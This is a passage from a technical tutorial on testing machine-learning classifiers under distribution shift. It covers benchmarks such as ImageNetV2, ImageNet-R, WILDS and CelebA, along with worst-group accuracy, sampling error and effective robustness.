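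Testing at high severity does not always show how a model will perform at milder levels either. When Li and colleagues added very noisy images to the training set, the models also improved on mild noise. But models trained on upright and strongly rotated digits could do worse on slightly rotated digits than models trained only on upright ones. One explanation for the collapse under noise is that models with standard training relied on small local details, which predict the digit well until the noise destroys them. The strongest evidence here comes from simple digits, and accuracy will collapse at different severities in different tasks, so it helps to plot accuracy against severity for the task at hand, with more levels near any steep fall.

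### New pictures of the same classes

Software can't produce a new camera angle or an artist's drawing, so other test sets consist of new pictures with ImageNet's classes.

*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) introduced ImageNetV2, a test set made by repeating the original ImageNet collection as closely as possible. The researchers searched the photo-sharing site Flickr, which had supplied many of the original images, paid annotators to check the candidates, and kept 10,000 images. They meant to hold everything fixed, so that any drop in accuracy would show how models cope with an ordinary new sample.

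To build ObjectNet, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) paid people to photograph objects in their own homes, with instructions about the object's rotation, the background and the viewpoint. A chair might lie on its side on a bed, for example. This deliberately breaks the usual link between an object and its surroundings without changing the kind of object. Of ObjectNet's 313 classes, 113 overlap with ImageNet's.

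ImageNet-R, from *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2021), has 30,000 paintings, cartoons, embroideries, toys and other renditions of objects from 200 ImageNet classes. Texture and style change while the class stays the same.

ImageNet-A has 7,500 unedited photographs covering another 200-class subset. For *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2021), Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues collected candidates from the web and kept only those that ResNet-50 misclassified. The test set therefore changes how hard the images are to classify but not the type of image, since all are photographs.

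The table compares the first results with those of a recent model. In *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) pretrained a large vision model without labels, then fitted a simple classifier to its outputs on ImageNet.

| Test set | First reported result | DINOv3, approximate |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, original | – | 88% |
| ImageNet-C | ResNet-50: mCE of 76.7 | mCE of 20 |
| ImageNetV2 | Models lost 11 to 14 points | 81% |
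| ObjectNet | Models lost 40 to 45 points | 79% |
| ImageNet-R | ResNet-50: 92% on ordinary photographs, 36% on renditions | 91% |
| ImageNet-A | DenseNet-121: 2% | 87% |

DINOv3's higher accuracy on ImageNet-R (91%) than on the original images (88%) doesn't show that it classifies drawings better than photographs, because choosing among ImageNet-R's 200 classes is easier than choosing among the original 1,000. ResNet-50 is about 76% accurate on ordinary photographs with all 1,000 classes and 92% with ImageNet-R's 200. Its drop on renditions is therefore 56 points when the classes match, rather than the 40 points that the 1,000-class baseline would give.

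ImageNet-A's images were selected because ResNet-50 misclassified them, so ResNet-50 scores close to zero on the set, and models that make similar mistakes also score low. These scores therefore can't estimate accuracy in any real setting. Selecting errors also selects mislabeled images. Suppose that 1% of the candidates have a wrong label, and that the filtering model gets 10% of the others wrong and disagrees with every wrong label. Then 0.01/(0.01 + 0.099), or about 9%, of the selected images have a wrong label. Storkey's warning about selection that depends on y applies here, so people need to check the labels in a set like this after the filtering.

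### The dispute over ImageNetV2

A loss of 11 to 14 points is surprising for a test set meant to match the old one. Recht and colleagues had asked at least ten annotators about each image and recorded its selection frequency, the share who agreed that it showed the class. They then chose new images so that, within each class, the selection frequencies matched those of the original images. The loss was very sensitive to this choice. When they instead chose the images with the highest frequencies, models scored slightly better than on the original ImageNet. Recht and colleagues concluded that models struggle with images only slightly harder than those in the original test set.

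Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) argued in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* that the matching itself had made the new images harder. Ten annotators give only a noisy estimate of how many people would recognise an object. Raw search results also contain more unclear images than ImageNet, which people had already cleaned. An image from the raw results with a high measured frequency is therefore more likely than an ImageNet image with the same frequency to be an unclear one that its annotators happened to recognise.

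To see the size of the effect, suppose that 90% of people would recognise a clear image and 50% an unclear one, and that 80% of ImageNet images are clear but only 40% of the new candidates are. Exactly eight of ten annotators will accept a clear image with probability 0.194 and an unclear one with probability 0.044. By Bayes' rule, 95% of the ImageNet images with this result are clear, compared with 75% of the new candidates. Both groups have a measured frequency of 0.8, but the true average recognition rate is 0.88 for the ImageNet images and 0.80 for the new candidates.

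After correcting for this bias, Engstrom and colleagues estimated that 3.6 points (±1.5) of an 11.7-point drop (±1.0) remained unexplained. By their estimate, the way the images were selected caused about two-thirds of the drop.

That explains why ImageNetV2 has more difficult images, but not why models fail on them. Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, had five trained people classify images from both sets, after reviewing the labels to allow for images with several correct answers. The people were equally accurate on both sets, while every model did worse on the new one. The drop is therefore evidence of a real weakness in the models, but a poor estimate of how much accuracy they would lose on a new sample that matched the original distribution. The difference in difficulty matters less for comparing models, because models that did better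 on the old set generally did better on the new one too.

### New hospitals, equipment and genres

Another method is to split existing data by where they came from, training on some places and testing on others, rather than finding or making images for the purpose as the sets above do. Koh and colleagues built much of WILDS this way. In Camelyon17, a WILDS dataset, the task is to detect whether a small patch of a tissue slide contains tumour. The patients, slide staining and scanner differ between hospitals, but the task stays the same. With standard training, accuracy was 93.2% on new patches from the training hospitals and 70.3% on a hospital that was not in training. Accuracy on that hospital had a standard deviation of about 6 points across training runs that differed only in their random starting point, so testing a single run could have given a very different result.

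The RETINA country split does the same with eye scans. Band, Rudner and colleagues (2021) built it for *Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks*, taking the training scans from the United States and the shifted test scans from India. Tran and colleagues compared Plex on this split with the best earlier models, ResNet-50 networks trained only on the scans. They pretrained the large version of Plex either on JFT, a private Google collection of up to 4 billion web images, or on ImageNet-21K, a larger version of ImageNet. "Plain" in the table means the same pretrained network without Plex's additions, which are an efficient form of ensembling and a last layer that models uncertainty.

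| Model | Accuracy, source | Accuracy, target | Log-likelihood, source | Log-likelihood, target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ensemble | 91.6% | 87.6% | −0.25 | −0.92 |
| ResNet-50, single | 90.9% | 86.8% | −0.29 | −1.07 |
| Plain, JFT | 88.7% | 85.5% | −0.30 | −0.49 |
| Plain, ImageNet-21K | 89.8% | 87.2% | −0.32 | −0.59 |
| Plex, JFT | 90.0% | 88.8% | −0.28 | −0.45 |
| Plex, ImageNet-21K | 89.8% | 88.4% | −0.28 | −0.44 |

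The ensemble is the most accurate model on the source but loses four points on the target, where both versions of Plex overtake it. Plex's gain in accuracy needed its additions as well as pretraining, since neither plain pretrained network is as accurate on the target as the ensemble. Tran and colleagues' own figures therefore don't quite support their claim that pretraining produced the improvement. The gain is also only about one point, and the published tables give no error bars.

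The difference is much larger in the predicted probabilities. On the target, both ResNet-50 models classify about 87% of the scans correctly, but their log-likelihoods are below −0.693, the value for a forecast that gives every scan a probability of 50%.

Meanwhile AUROC rose on the target, from 92.5% to 94.1% for the ensemble and from 88.9% to 95.2% for Plex with ImageNet-21K. The models were better at ranking sick patients above healthy ones in the new population, yet they classified a smaller share of patients correctly. The new equipment may have shifted all the scores, so that the old threshold is in the wrong place. The new population may have a different share of sick patients, or more cases that are obviously healthy or obviously diseased. The graders in the two countries may also have used different cutoffs between healthy and diseased. Only the first of these explanations would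 be a plain covariate shift with a simple remedy, a new threshold.

For text, a new genre is the equivalent of a new hospital. MultiNLI's training data come from sources such as fiction, government reports and telephone conversations. A second test set, MNLI-mismatched, uses five other genres, including fundraising letters and face-to-face conversations. The task is still to decide how two sentences relate. Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2018) introduced the collection in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* and found almost no drop, with their best baseline scoring about 72% on both sets.

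Tran and colleagues found the same with much stronger models. On their measure of predictive performance, the large Plex language model scored 0.965 on familiar genres and 0.967 on new ones, and the same model without the additions scored 0.963 on both. They describe this as a low degree of shift. A model that passes has shown that it can handle new genres such as fundraising letters, which may not be much harder than its training data.

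In their harder test, Tran and colleagues took models trained to detect toxic comments among Wikipedia editors and applied them to readers' comments on about 50 news sites. The large Plex model fell from 0.890 to 0.816, while the plain model fell from 0.886 to 0.823. The plain model also did better on the news sites at the two smaller sizes. These results are a clear exception to their summary that Plex is significantly better under covariate shift in general.

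Tran and colleagues plot their results on ImageNet-C, ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-V2. The large Plex model pretrained on JFT did best on all four, and accuracy rose with model size. Plex was no better than the plain network on two sets of video frames, which test whether a model also gives the right answer on neighbouring frames.

### Checking that the labels keep their meaning

Each of these tests assumes that p(y | x) stays the same, an assumption that is safer for some than for others. A corrupted image keeps the label of the clean image, even if fog has hidden the object completely. No model can be expected to label such an image correctly, and people shown only the foggy version would not agree on the label. Rotation works for digits only up to a point, since a 6 turned by 180 degrees becomes a 9. Li and colleagues stopped at 100 degrees. When the data come from a new hospital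 or website, different people assigned the labels, perhaps under different instructions. Wikipedia comments and news comments got their toxicity labels in separate projects, so part of Plex's drop in performance there may come from differences in labeling.

A tester can check whether the source and target were labelled by the same standard by relabelling a sample of each. The tester draws 200 random examples from each dataset, shuffles them together, hides where each came from, and has the same annotators label them all under the source's instructions. If the new labels match the recorded ones for 95% of the source examples and 80% of the target examples, the 15-point gap has a standard error of about 3 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. A model that always gave the annotators' answer would also appear to lose 15 points, so a drop of that size would not be evidence against a model.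 For corrupted images, the annotators should see only the corrupted version.

Hiding the origin isn't always possible, since anyone can tell a drawing from a photograph. If annotators disagree, one label per example isn't enough to estimate p(y | x). When 80% of people would choose a label, the share among ten annotators has a standard error of 13 percentage points, and among fifty it is still 6. CIFAR-10H, a relabelled test set of small images that Tran and colleagues use, has more than 50 labels per image on average. Their equivalent for ImageNet is less complete because nobody had asked people about images where several models all agreed with the original label. Tran and colleagues treat those labels as certain.

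### When the model has already seen the shift

ImageNet-R was a test of covariate shift for ResNet-50 because ImageNet has hardly any drawings. Many current models are pretrained on hundreds of millions of web images, including many drawings. Their source distribution includes this pretraining data, so ImageNet-R mostly changes the proportion of drawings, which is a subpopulation shift in the terms of the previous section. A high score then shows that the model has learned to recognise drawings, not that it could have recognised them without seeing any in training.

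*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) tested how much this matters for CLIP, a model that learns to match web images with their captions and can then classify an image by comparing it with the class names. CLIP had done remarkably well on ImageNet-R and similar sets, and its scores had stayed high when an earlier study removed near-duplicates of the test images from CLIP's training data. But at least 6.4% of the remaining images were renditions, so CLIP could have learned from other drawings of the same kind.

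To remove the whole category, Mayilvahanan and colleagues labelled 19,000 web images by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous, mainly by whether fine texture was visible. They trained classifiers on these labels and applied them to LAION-200M, a deduplicated collection of about 200 million web images with captions. At least 7.9% were renditions, against at least 0.4% in ImageNet's training set. Setting the classifiers to be right 98% of the time when they assigned an image to a category left them with 57 million natural images and 16 million renditions. They then trained CLIP from scratch on different sets of about 57 million images each:

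| Training images | Accuracy on natural images | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Natural, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random sample of LAION-200M | 37.0% | 39.6% |

On most of the rendition test sets, the model trained only on natural images was about 0.4 times as accurate as one trained on a random sample, though its accuracy on natural images did not fall. This ratio barely changed between 4 million and 57 million training images, so there is no sign that more natural images would close the gap. They do help a little, because models trained on more of them needed fewer renditions to reach the same accuracy.

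The first and third rows differ in two ways, because the random sample also contains many ambiguous images that the natural set excludes. Comparing the first row with the second is cleaner, since they differ only in the replaced images. But Mayilvahanan and colleagues did not control which objects the renditions showed, so some of the gain could come from training on more of the test's classes. The models were also small and not very accurate, so applying the result to the largest current models is an extrapolation.

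The test sets were mixed too. Of 1,000 images they labelled from ImageNet-R, 859 were clearly renditions, 119 were ambiguous and 22 were natural. The figures in the table are for cleaned test sets. On the original ones, the model trained only on natural images scored 22.0% on renditions, about four points higher than on the cleaned ones, which overstates its accuracy on renditions.

DINOv3 learned from about 1.7 billion Instagram images and Plex from up to 4 billion images in JFT, and neither collection was filtered to exclude drawings. Their results on ImageNet-R are good evidence that they will work on drawings, which is all many users need to know, but weak evidence about styles that the training data lack. On ImageNet-A, ObjectNet and ImageNetV2, which contain photographs, removing renditions from CLIP's training data made little difference to its accuracy relative to its ImageNet accuracy.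 But that experiment doesn't test whether CLIP had seen similar photographs.

A model pretrained on web images can still do badly under a shift that is rare on the web. Li and colleagues fitted a simple classifier to CLIP's outputs on clean digits and compared it with a ResNet-50 trained from scratch on the same digits. Both were nearly perfect on clean images, but at the mildest of ten noise levels, CLIP was more than 40 points behind. On rotated digits, CLIP was only slightly worse than the ResNet-50 under mild rotation and much better under strong rotation. Li and colleagues suspect that CLIP's pretraining images include plenty of rotated objects but very little noise of this kind.

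If the pretraining data are open, a tester can search them for the test images and then, with a classifier like the one for renditions, for images of the same type. If the data are closed, the tester can use pictures taken after the model was trained, which can't be in the data, although similar ones can. Language models raise the same problem, since text in almost any genre is on the web. The wording of their prompts can also change, which is a kind of shift that image classifiers don't have.

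## Testing accuracy on subpopulations

A model's overall score on a mixed test set mostly reflects the groups with the most examples. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (Jo, Kim and Chae, 2025) reports that standard training on Waterbirds gave 97.3% accuracy averaged over the training mix, but only 62.6% in the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. On CelebA the two figures were 94.9% and 47.7%. To find such gaps, a tester has to decide which groups to compare and collect enough examples of each.

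### Crossing an attribute with the label

Most tests define a group by an attribute and a label together. The Waterbirds training set has 3,498 landbirds on land, 1,057 waterbirds on water, 184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land. In the test set, half the birds of each kind appear on each background, so the background no longer predicts the kind of bird. CelebA crosses hair colour with gender, but its test set keeps roughly the training proportions. Only 180 of its 19,962 test images show blond men.

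The task in CivilComments is to predict whether an internet comment is toxic. Its attributes are mentions of eight identities: male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religions, Black and White. Grouping comments by both identity and label separates false alarms from missed toxic comments. For example, every error on non-toxic comments that mention Muslims is a false alarm. A model that never flagged anything would be about 82% accurate overall but 0% accurate in every toxic group.

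Yang and colleagues give these sizes for the training sets:

| Dataset | Groups | Training examples | Largest group | Smallest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Bird and background | 4,795 | 3,498 | 56 |
| CelebA | Hair colour and gender | 162,770 | 71,629 | 1,387 |
| CivilComments | Toxicity and identity | 148,304 | 31,282 | 1,003 |

The list of groups limits what the test can find. CivilComments' eight identities don't include age or disability, for instance, so the test gives no result for comments about either. A comment can also mention several identities, so the tester has to decide whether to count it in each group or only once.

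### Rare wording and rare requests

Tran and colleagues define groups in three other ways in their language tests. For models trained on MultiNLI, they use HANS as the subpopulation test. Its sentence pairs share most of their words, but the second sentence often doesn't follow from the first. For example, "The lawyer thanked the judge" does not imply "The judge thanked the lawyer", but a model that relies on shared words will answer that it does.

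CivilCommentsIdentity consists of news-site comments that annotators also labelled for mentions of identity groups. The models were trained on Wikipedia comments, as in the earlier test on news sites, so both the website and the mix of groups differ between training and testing. A tester would have to compare accuracy on this dataset with accuracy on news-site comments in general to see how the identity terms affect it.

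NaLUE-tail defines its groups by label alone. NaLUE contains more than 50,000 requests to chatbots, and for each one the model must identify the general area, the service and the user's intention, such as ordering food through Uber. The tail set covers 28 rare intentions out of roughly 260.

Plex's calibration error was about 3% lower than the plain model's, averaged over HANS, NaLUE-tail and MNLI-mismatched. MNLI-mismatched tests new genres, so the average doesn't show how much of the gain came from the rare groups. The average also excludes the toxicity data, where toxic comments are too rare for calibration error to be informative.

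In another test, models could pass their least certain answers to a human expert. Larger models almost always did better, and this largely held for rare groups too. But on toxic comments, Plex did worse than Monte Carlo dropout, an older method that averages several predictions made with random parts of the network switched off.

### Subclasses missing from training

BREEDS tests groups with no training examples at all. Santurkar and colleagues built it from ImageNet without collecting or altering any images:

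1. They started from WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning and that already contains ImageNet's classes. They rearranged it by hand because WordNet groups things that look nothing alike ("umbrella" and "roof" are both coverings) and divides some categories much more finely than others. Its branch for dogs is 25 times the size of its branch for cats.
2. They chose a level of the new hierarchy and made each category at that level a label, such as "bear" or "ape".
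3. They drew the same number of ImageNet classes at random for each label and dropped labels that had too few.
4. They split each label's classes at random, half for the source and half for the target.
5. They trained models on the source and tested them on new images from both halves.

This produced four tasks. Entity-13 has 13 broad labels with 20 subclasses each, and Entity-30 has 30 labels with 8 each. Living-17 and Non-living-26 have 4 subclasses per label, so a Living-17 model learns "bear" from two kinds of bear and has to recognise two others. All the images come from one collection, so a drop in accuracy can't be due to a change in how the photographs were gathered, whereas with ImageNetV2 it could be.

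A drop in accuracy would mean little if a label's source and target subclasses had nothing visible in common. Santurkar and colleagues therefore showed people source images from two unnamed labels and asked them to sort target images into the two sets. People lost only a little accuracy on the unfamiliar subclasses, and on Entity-30 and Living-17 the loss was within the margin of error. Models lost more than 30% in most cases on the full tasks. On the two-label task, the best model, a DenseNet-121, was more accurate than people on source images but less accurate on target images.

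A model pretrained on web images has probably seen all four kinds of bear, so for that model the test measures accuracy when the proportions of subpopulations change, as ImageNet-R does.

### Groups nobody labelled

Sometimes the records don't show which patients belong to the group that matters. The radiologist Luke Oakden-Rayner and colleagues called this problem hidden stratification in 2020. One of their examples is detecting collapsed lungs on chest X-rays, where many of the positive images show patients who already have a chest drain. Suppose 80% of the positive images show a drain, and the model detects 95% of those cases and 55% of the rest. It then detects 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 55% = 87% of all cases, but misses 45% of the untreated patients, who are the ones a hospital needs it to find.

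A tester can look for such groups by asking specialists which varieties of a label differ in appearance or urgency, and by reading through the model's errors. A tester can also use techniques from training methods that search for groups automatically. Jo and colleagues cite several such methods, which collect the examples with the highest loss or cluster the model's internal representations.

Examples picked because the model failed on them will show low accuracy even if the failures happened by chance. The tester therefore needs to describe the suspected group without referring to the model, for example as "no chest drain visible". The tester can then mark which examples in a fresh sample fit that description and measure the model's accuracy on them.

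### Measuring how uneven the training data are

Yang and colleagues use two measures to compare datasets. The first, normalised entropy, shows how evenly the examples divide among the labels. The entropy of the label is

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y),

and dividing it by log₂ of the number of labels gives 1 for an even split and values near 0 when almost every example has the same label. The same formula applies to an attribute A.

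The second, normalised mutual information, shows how strongly attribute and label go together:

2 I(A; Y)/(H(A) + H(Y)), where I(A; Y) = H(A) + H(Y) − H(A, Y).

Normalised mutual information is 0 when the label Y and the attribute A are independent and 1 when each determines the other. The Waterbirds training set has 3,682 landbirds and 1,113 waterbirds, so H(Y) = 0.782 bits. The backgrounds are 3,554 land and 1,241 water, so H(A) = 0.825 bits. The four groups together have an entropy of 1.068 bits. The mutual information is H(Y) + H(A) minus this joint entropy, which is 0.538 bits (0.539 from the rounded figures), and the normalised value is 0.67.

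Yang and colleagues also get 0.67. Their table gives the unnormalised mutual information in nats (0.37) but the entropies in bits, so putting the published figures straight into the formula gives 0.46.

A dataset with a low value can still be hard. CelebA has a value of 0.11 and CivilComments 0.02, but in Yang and colleagues' experiments, standard training had lower worst-group accuracy on both (57.6% and 63.2%) than on Waterbirds (69.1%).

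The measure also falls when one label is rare. In CXRMultisite, 90% of the patients with pneumonia come from one hospital's collection and 90% of the healthy patients from another's. Because only about 1.5% of patients have pneumonia, the normalised mutual information is 0.13. With the same 90% split but equal numbers of sick and healthy patients, it would be 0.53. The measure also doesn't depend on the model. Yang and colleagues point out that a strongly correlated attribute does no harm if the model can't detect it in the input.

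### Why the worst mix is a single group

Suppose the tester has no idea what proportions the target will have and wants the worst result that any mix could produce. Let ℓ_g be the model's average loss in group g and β_g the group's share of the target. The loss on the target is

L(β) = Σ β_g ℓ_g, with β_g ≥ 0 and Σ β_g = 1.

The ℓ_g are fixed, so L is linear in the shares. As a weighted average, L can't exceed the largest ℓ_g, and a target made up entirely of the worst group reaches this limit. With three groups, the possible mixes form a triangle and the loss is a tilted flat surface above it, so the highest point is at a corner. (If two groups tie for worst, every mix of those two is equally bad.)

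Worst-group accuracy therefore describes an extreme target, one made up entirely of the worst group. The earlier CelebA model had 98% accuracy on three groups and 40% on blond men. If the tester knows that blond men never exceed 5% of the images, the lowest possible accuracy is 0.95 × 98% + 0.05 × 40% = 95.1%. When every group's share has a limit, the tester can find the lowest accuracy by giving the worst group its maximum share, then the next worst, and so on until the shares add up to 1. Jo and colleagues allow for such limits in their theory but drop them in their experiments, because studies of spurious correlation usually assume that nobody knows the future proportions.

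The argument works for any score that averages over examples, including accuracy, log-likelihood and the Brier score. It doesn't work for AUROC, which compares positive examples with negative ones, so the worst case is a pair of groups, one positive and one negative. For a toxicity model, the pair might be toxic comments that mention no identity and harmless comments that mention Muslims.

### Sampling error in small groups

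The groups of most interest are often the smallest. At 80% accuracy on 50 examples, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2/50), or 5.7 percentage points, so the 95% interval extends about 11 points either side. This formula is unreliable near 100% accuracy, and gives an interval of zero width if a model gets all 50 examples right. The Wilson interval, a standard alternative for small samples, runs from 93% to 100% in that case, and from 67% to 89% for 40 correct out of 50.

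The lowest measured accuracy among several groups tends to underestimate the true lowest accuracy, because the group with the lowest score often scored low partly by chance. The table assumes a model that is exactly 80% accurate in each of ten groups. The third column gives intervals widened so that all ten contain the true accuracy in about 95% of tests.

| Test examples per group | 95% interval for one group | Interval covering all ten groups | Expected lowest score among the ten |
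|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | ±11.1 points | ±15.9 points | 71% |
| 100 | ±7.8 points | ±11.2 points | 74% |
| 250 | ±5.0 points | ±7.1 points | 76% |
| 1,000 | ±2.5 points | ±3.6 points | 78% |

With 50 test examples per group, a model that is equally accurate on every group appears to have one group nine points below the rest. This apparent gap grows with the number of groups. NICO++, one of Yang and colleagues' image datasets, combines 60 classes with 6 settings such as "autumn" and "dim", with a target of 50 test images per combination. If a model's true accuracy were 80% in each of 350 groups of that size, its lowest measured accuracy would still average about 62%. Some of the groups must have fewer than 50 images, because one training method had a worst-group accuracy of 33.3% in all three of its runs, and no whole number of correct answers out of 50 gives that figure.

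Splitting the test data removes most of the bias. The tester finds the worst group on one half and measures its accuracy on the other. This estimate can be slightly higher than the true minimum, because the group that does worst on the first half may not be the true worst group.

Published comparisons often depend on very few images. In Jo and colleagues' results on the ordinary CelebA test set, seven methods had worst-group accuracies between 88.8% and 91.0%. If blond men were the worst group for each method, that range corresponds to four of the 180 test images of blond men. The margins reported with these scores, such as ±0.4 points, are standard deviations over three training runs. They don't include the uncertainty from having only 180 images, which is about ±4.5 points at this accuracy.

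Testing two models on the same images makes the comparison more precise, because only the images on which they disagree affect the difference in accuracy. Suppose model A alone is right on 10 of the 180 images and model B alone on 6. A leads by 2.2 points, but the standard error of that lead is also 2.2 points, so the lead could easily be due to chance.

For each group, a report should give the number of test examples, the number of correct answers and a confidence interval for accuracy, with the variation across training runs in a separate column. It should also say how many groups the tester examined and whether the tester chose them before seeing the results. At 80% accuracy, about 250 examples per group are enough for a margin of ±5 points, and about 500 are enough if that margin has to hold for ten groups at once. If a group is too small for this, the tester should report its counts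 and make no claim about which model is better on it.

### Precision and the average over groups

When groups combine an attribute with a label, accuracy in a group is recall, the share of that group's cases that the model labels correctly. It doesn't show how often the model is right when it predicts "blond". The table compares two invented models using the actual image counts from CelebA's test set.

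| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on blond men | 40% | 85% |
| Accuracy on blond women | 90% | 95% |
| Accuracy on people who are not blond | 98% | 90% |
| Worst-group accuracy | 40% | 85% |
| Average over the four groups | 81.5% | 90.0% |
| Overall accuracy on the test set | 96.5% | 90.6% |
| Share of "blond" predictions that are correct | 86.9% | 59.2% |

Model B predicts "blond" more readily, which helps it find blond men. But it also mislabels 10% of the 17,302 people who are not blond, and these errors total more than nine times the number of blond men in the test set. If "blond" were a disease, B would miss fewer patients in the rare group but lead to unnecessary treatment for many more healthy people.

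Yang and colleagues found that trained models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower worst-case precision (the lowest precision for any label) and higher calibration error. They call this trade-off fundamental, which seems too strong, since a model that made no mistakes would score perfectly on every measure. Their evidence is a correlation among the models they trained, but it is reason enough to report precision and calibration error alongside worst-group accuracy.

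The average over groups in the table is called adjusted accuracy. It gives every group the same weight, so it equals overall accuracy on a test set with groups of equal size. In *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026) use it to choose which groups to collect more training data for. Their method follows the slope of the score as the group proportions change. The average suits this method because it changes smoothly, whereas worst-group accuracy has no well-defined slope where one group replaces another as the worst.

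Adjusted accuracy is also less noisy. For a model that is 90% accurate in every CelebA group, the 95% interval is about ±1.2 points for adjusted accuracy and ±4.4 points for accuracy on blond men alone. But gains in one group can hide losses in another. Pan and colleagues tested four methods that retrain only a model's last layer. On CelebA, the methods' adjusted accuracies ranged from 89.1% to 90.9%, and their worst-group accuracies ranged from 80.7% to 87.5%. Two of the methods differed by only 0.4 points in adjusted accuracy but by 4.9 points in worst-group accuracy.

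### When a group changes from within

Both worst-group and adjusted accuracy assume that each group looks the same in the target as in the test set. Jo and colleagues tested what happens when this assumption fails. They limited waterbirds on land to waterfowl such as mallards and grebes in the Waterbirds training set, and to seabirds such as puffins and pelicans in the test set. The label, the backgrounds and the definition of the group stayed the same.

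Models trained with Group DRO, which minimises the loss in the worst group, had a worst-group accuracy of 91.7% with the changed species, compared with 94.1% on the ordinary split. Part of this drop may be unrelated to the change, since seabirds could be harder to recognise than the usual mix of birds.

The 94.1% comes from a corrected version of Waterbirds. The original mislabels three landbird species as waterbirds, and Group DRO scored 90.6% on it. A tester who compared 91.7% with 90.6% would have concluded that changing the species made the task easier. Correcting the labels changed accuracy by 3.5 points, while changing the species changed it by 2.4.

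The same experiment on CelebA had a much larger effect. Jo and colleagues trained models on blond men without glasses and tested them on blond men with glasses. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy fell from 89.3% to 59.8%, and that of PDE, the best method on the ordinary split, fell from 91.0% to 56.3%. Even with the method Jo and colleagues designed for changes within groups, it fell from 90.4% to 72.1%. Group DRO's average accuracy hardly changed, from 92.6% to 92.4%, because the average weights groups by their size in training and blond men make up less than 1% of the training images.

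A tester can run a similar check within any group that has labels for another attribute, for example by comparing accuracy on blond men with and without glasses. The intervals get wider because each part has fewer images than the whole group. CelebA's test set has only 180 blond men, few of whom wear glasses, so the tester would need to collect more images before drawing strong conclusions from the difference.

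## Comparing accuracy under shift with ordinary test accuracy

On CelebA, Group DRO's worst-group accuracy fell from 89.3% to 59.8% when the blond men in the test images wore glasses. A report could state this as an accuracy of 59.8%, a drop of 29.5 points or a ratio of 0.67. These give the same information about a single model, but the choice between them can change how several models rank.

### Four ways to state a result

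The table shows three invented models that choose between two labels. Ordinary accuracy is accuracy on held-out source data. A trend line, explained below, predicts the expected accuracy under shift from ordinary accuracy. Effective robustness is the actual accuracy under shift minus the expected accuracy.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary accuracy | 90% | 70% | 55% |
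| Accuracy under shift | 80% | 68% | 54% |
| Drop | 10 points | 2 points | 1 point |
| Ratio | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Expected accuracy under shift | 81.5% | 64.3% | 53.5% |
| Effective robustness | −1.5 points | +3.7 points | +0.5 points |

Model A is the most accurate under shift, model C has the smallest drop and the highest ratio, and model B has the highest effective robustness. Between A and B alone, A is more accurate under shift and B is better on the other three measures. The drop and the ratio can also give different rankings. A model that goes from 90% to 80% has a larger drop than one that goes from 60% to 52%, but it has a higher ratio (0.89 against 0.87).

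Someone choosing a model to deploy in the target setting should compare models by their accuracy under shift, because users there benefit only from correct answers on their own data. Model A gives them 12 more correct answers per 100 cases than model B.

The drop in accuracy is useful to someone who has already planned around a model's published score. If a clinic set aside staff time to correct ten errors in every 100 cases, it would need twice as much time after A's 10-point drop. The ratio is the share of accuracy that remains after the shift, so it helps in comparing tasks of very different difficulty. Losing 10 points is fairly mild for a model that starts at 90%, but it halves the accuracy of one that starts at 20%.

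Neither the drop nor the ratio is a good basis for choosing between models, because a model with low ordinary test accuracy has little accuracy to lose. A coin toss between two labels, for example, has a drop of zero and a ratio of 1. Effective robustness accounts for ordinary test accuracy, so researchers can use it to tell whether a training method helped a model cope with the shift or only made it more accurate in general.

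### Effective robustness and the trend line

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. They define the effective robustness of a model f as

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f)).

Here acc₁ is accuracy on the standard test set and acc₂ is accuracy under shift. The function β gives the accuracy under shift expected of a standard model with the same acc₁. Taori and colleagues estimated β by fitting a line to the results of 78 models trained without special robustness methods.

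The line is straight only on stretched axes. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, used the probit scale, which replaces an accuracy a with Φ⁻¹(a), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84.1% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. This gives more room to differences near 100%, where going from 98% to 99% halves the number of errors. (Taori and colleagues used the logit scale, log(a/(1 − a)), which has a similar effect.) On the probit scale, the trend is

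β(a) = Φ(slope × Φ⁻¹(a) + offset).

The table of invented models uses a slope of 0.7 and an offset of 0. For model A, Φ⁻¹(0.90) is 1.282, multiplying by 0.7 gives 0.897, and Φ(0.897) is 0.815. The model's expected accuracy is therefore 81.5%, and its actual accuracy of 80% is 1.5 percentage points lower.

A model's effective robustness can rise when the model gets worse. Miller and colleagues point out that mixing a model's answers with random guesses puts it above the line. For example, a model with 90% ordinary test accuracy and 81.5% accuracy under shift is exactly on the line. Replacing half its answers with coin tosses lowers these accuracies to 70% and 65.8%. The expected accuracy under shift for a model with 70% ordinary test accuracy is 64.3%, so its effective robustness rises from zero to nearly 1.5 points.

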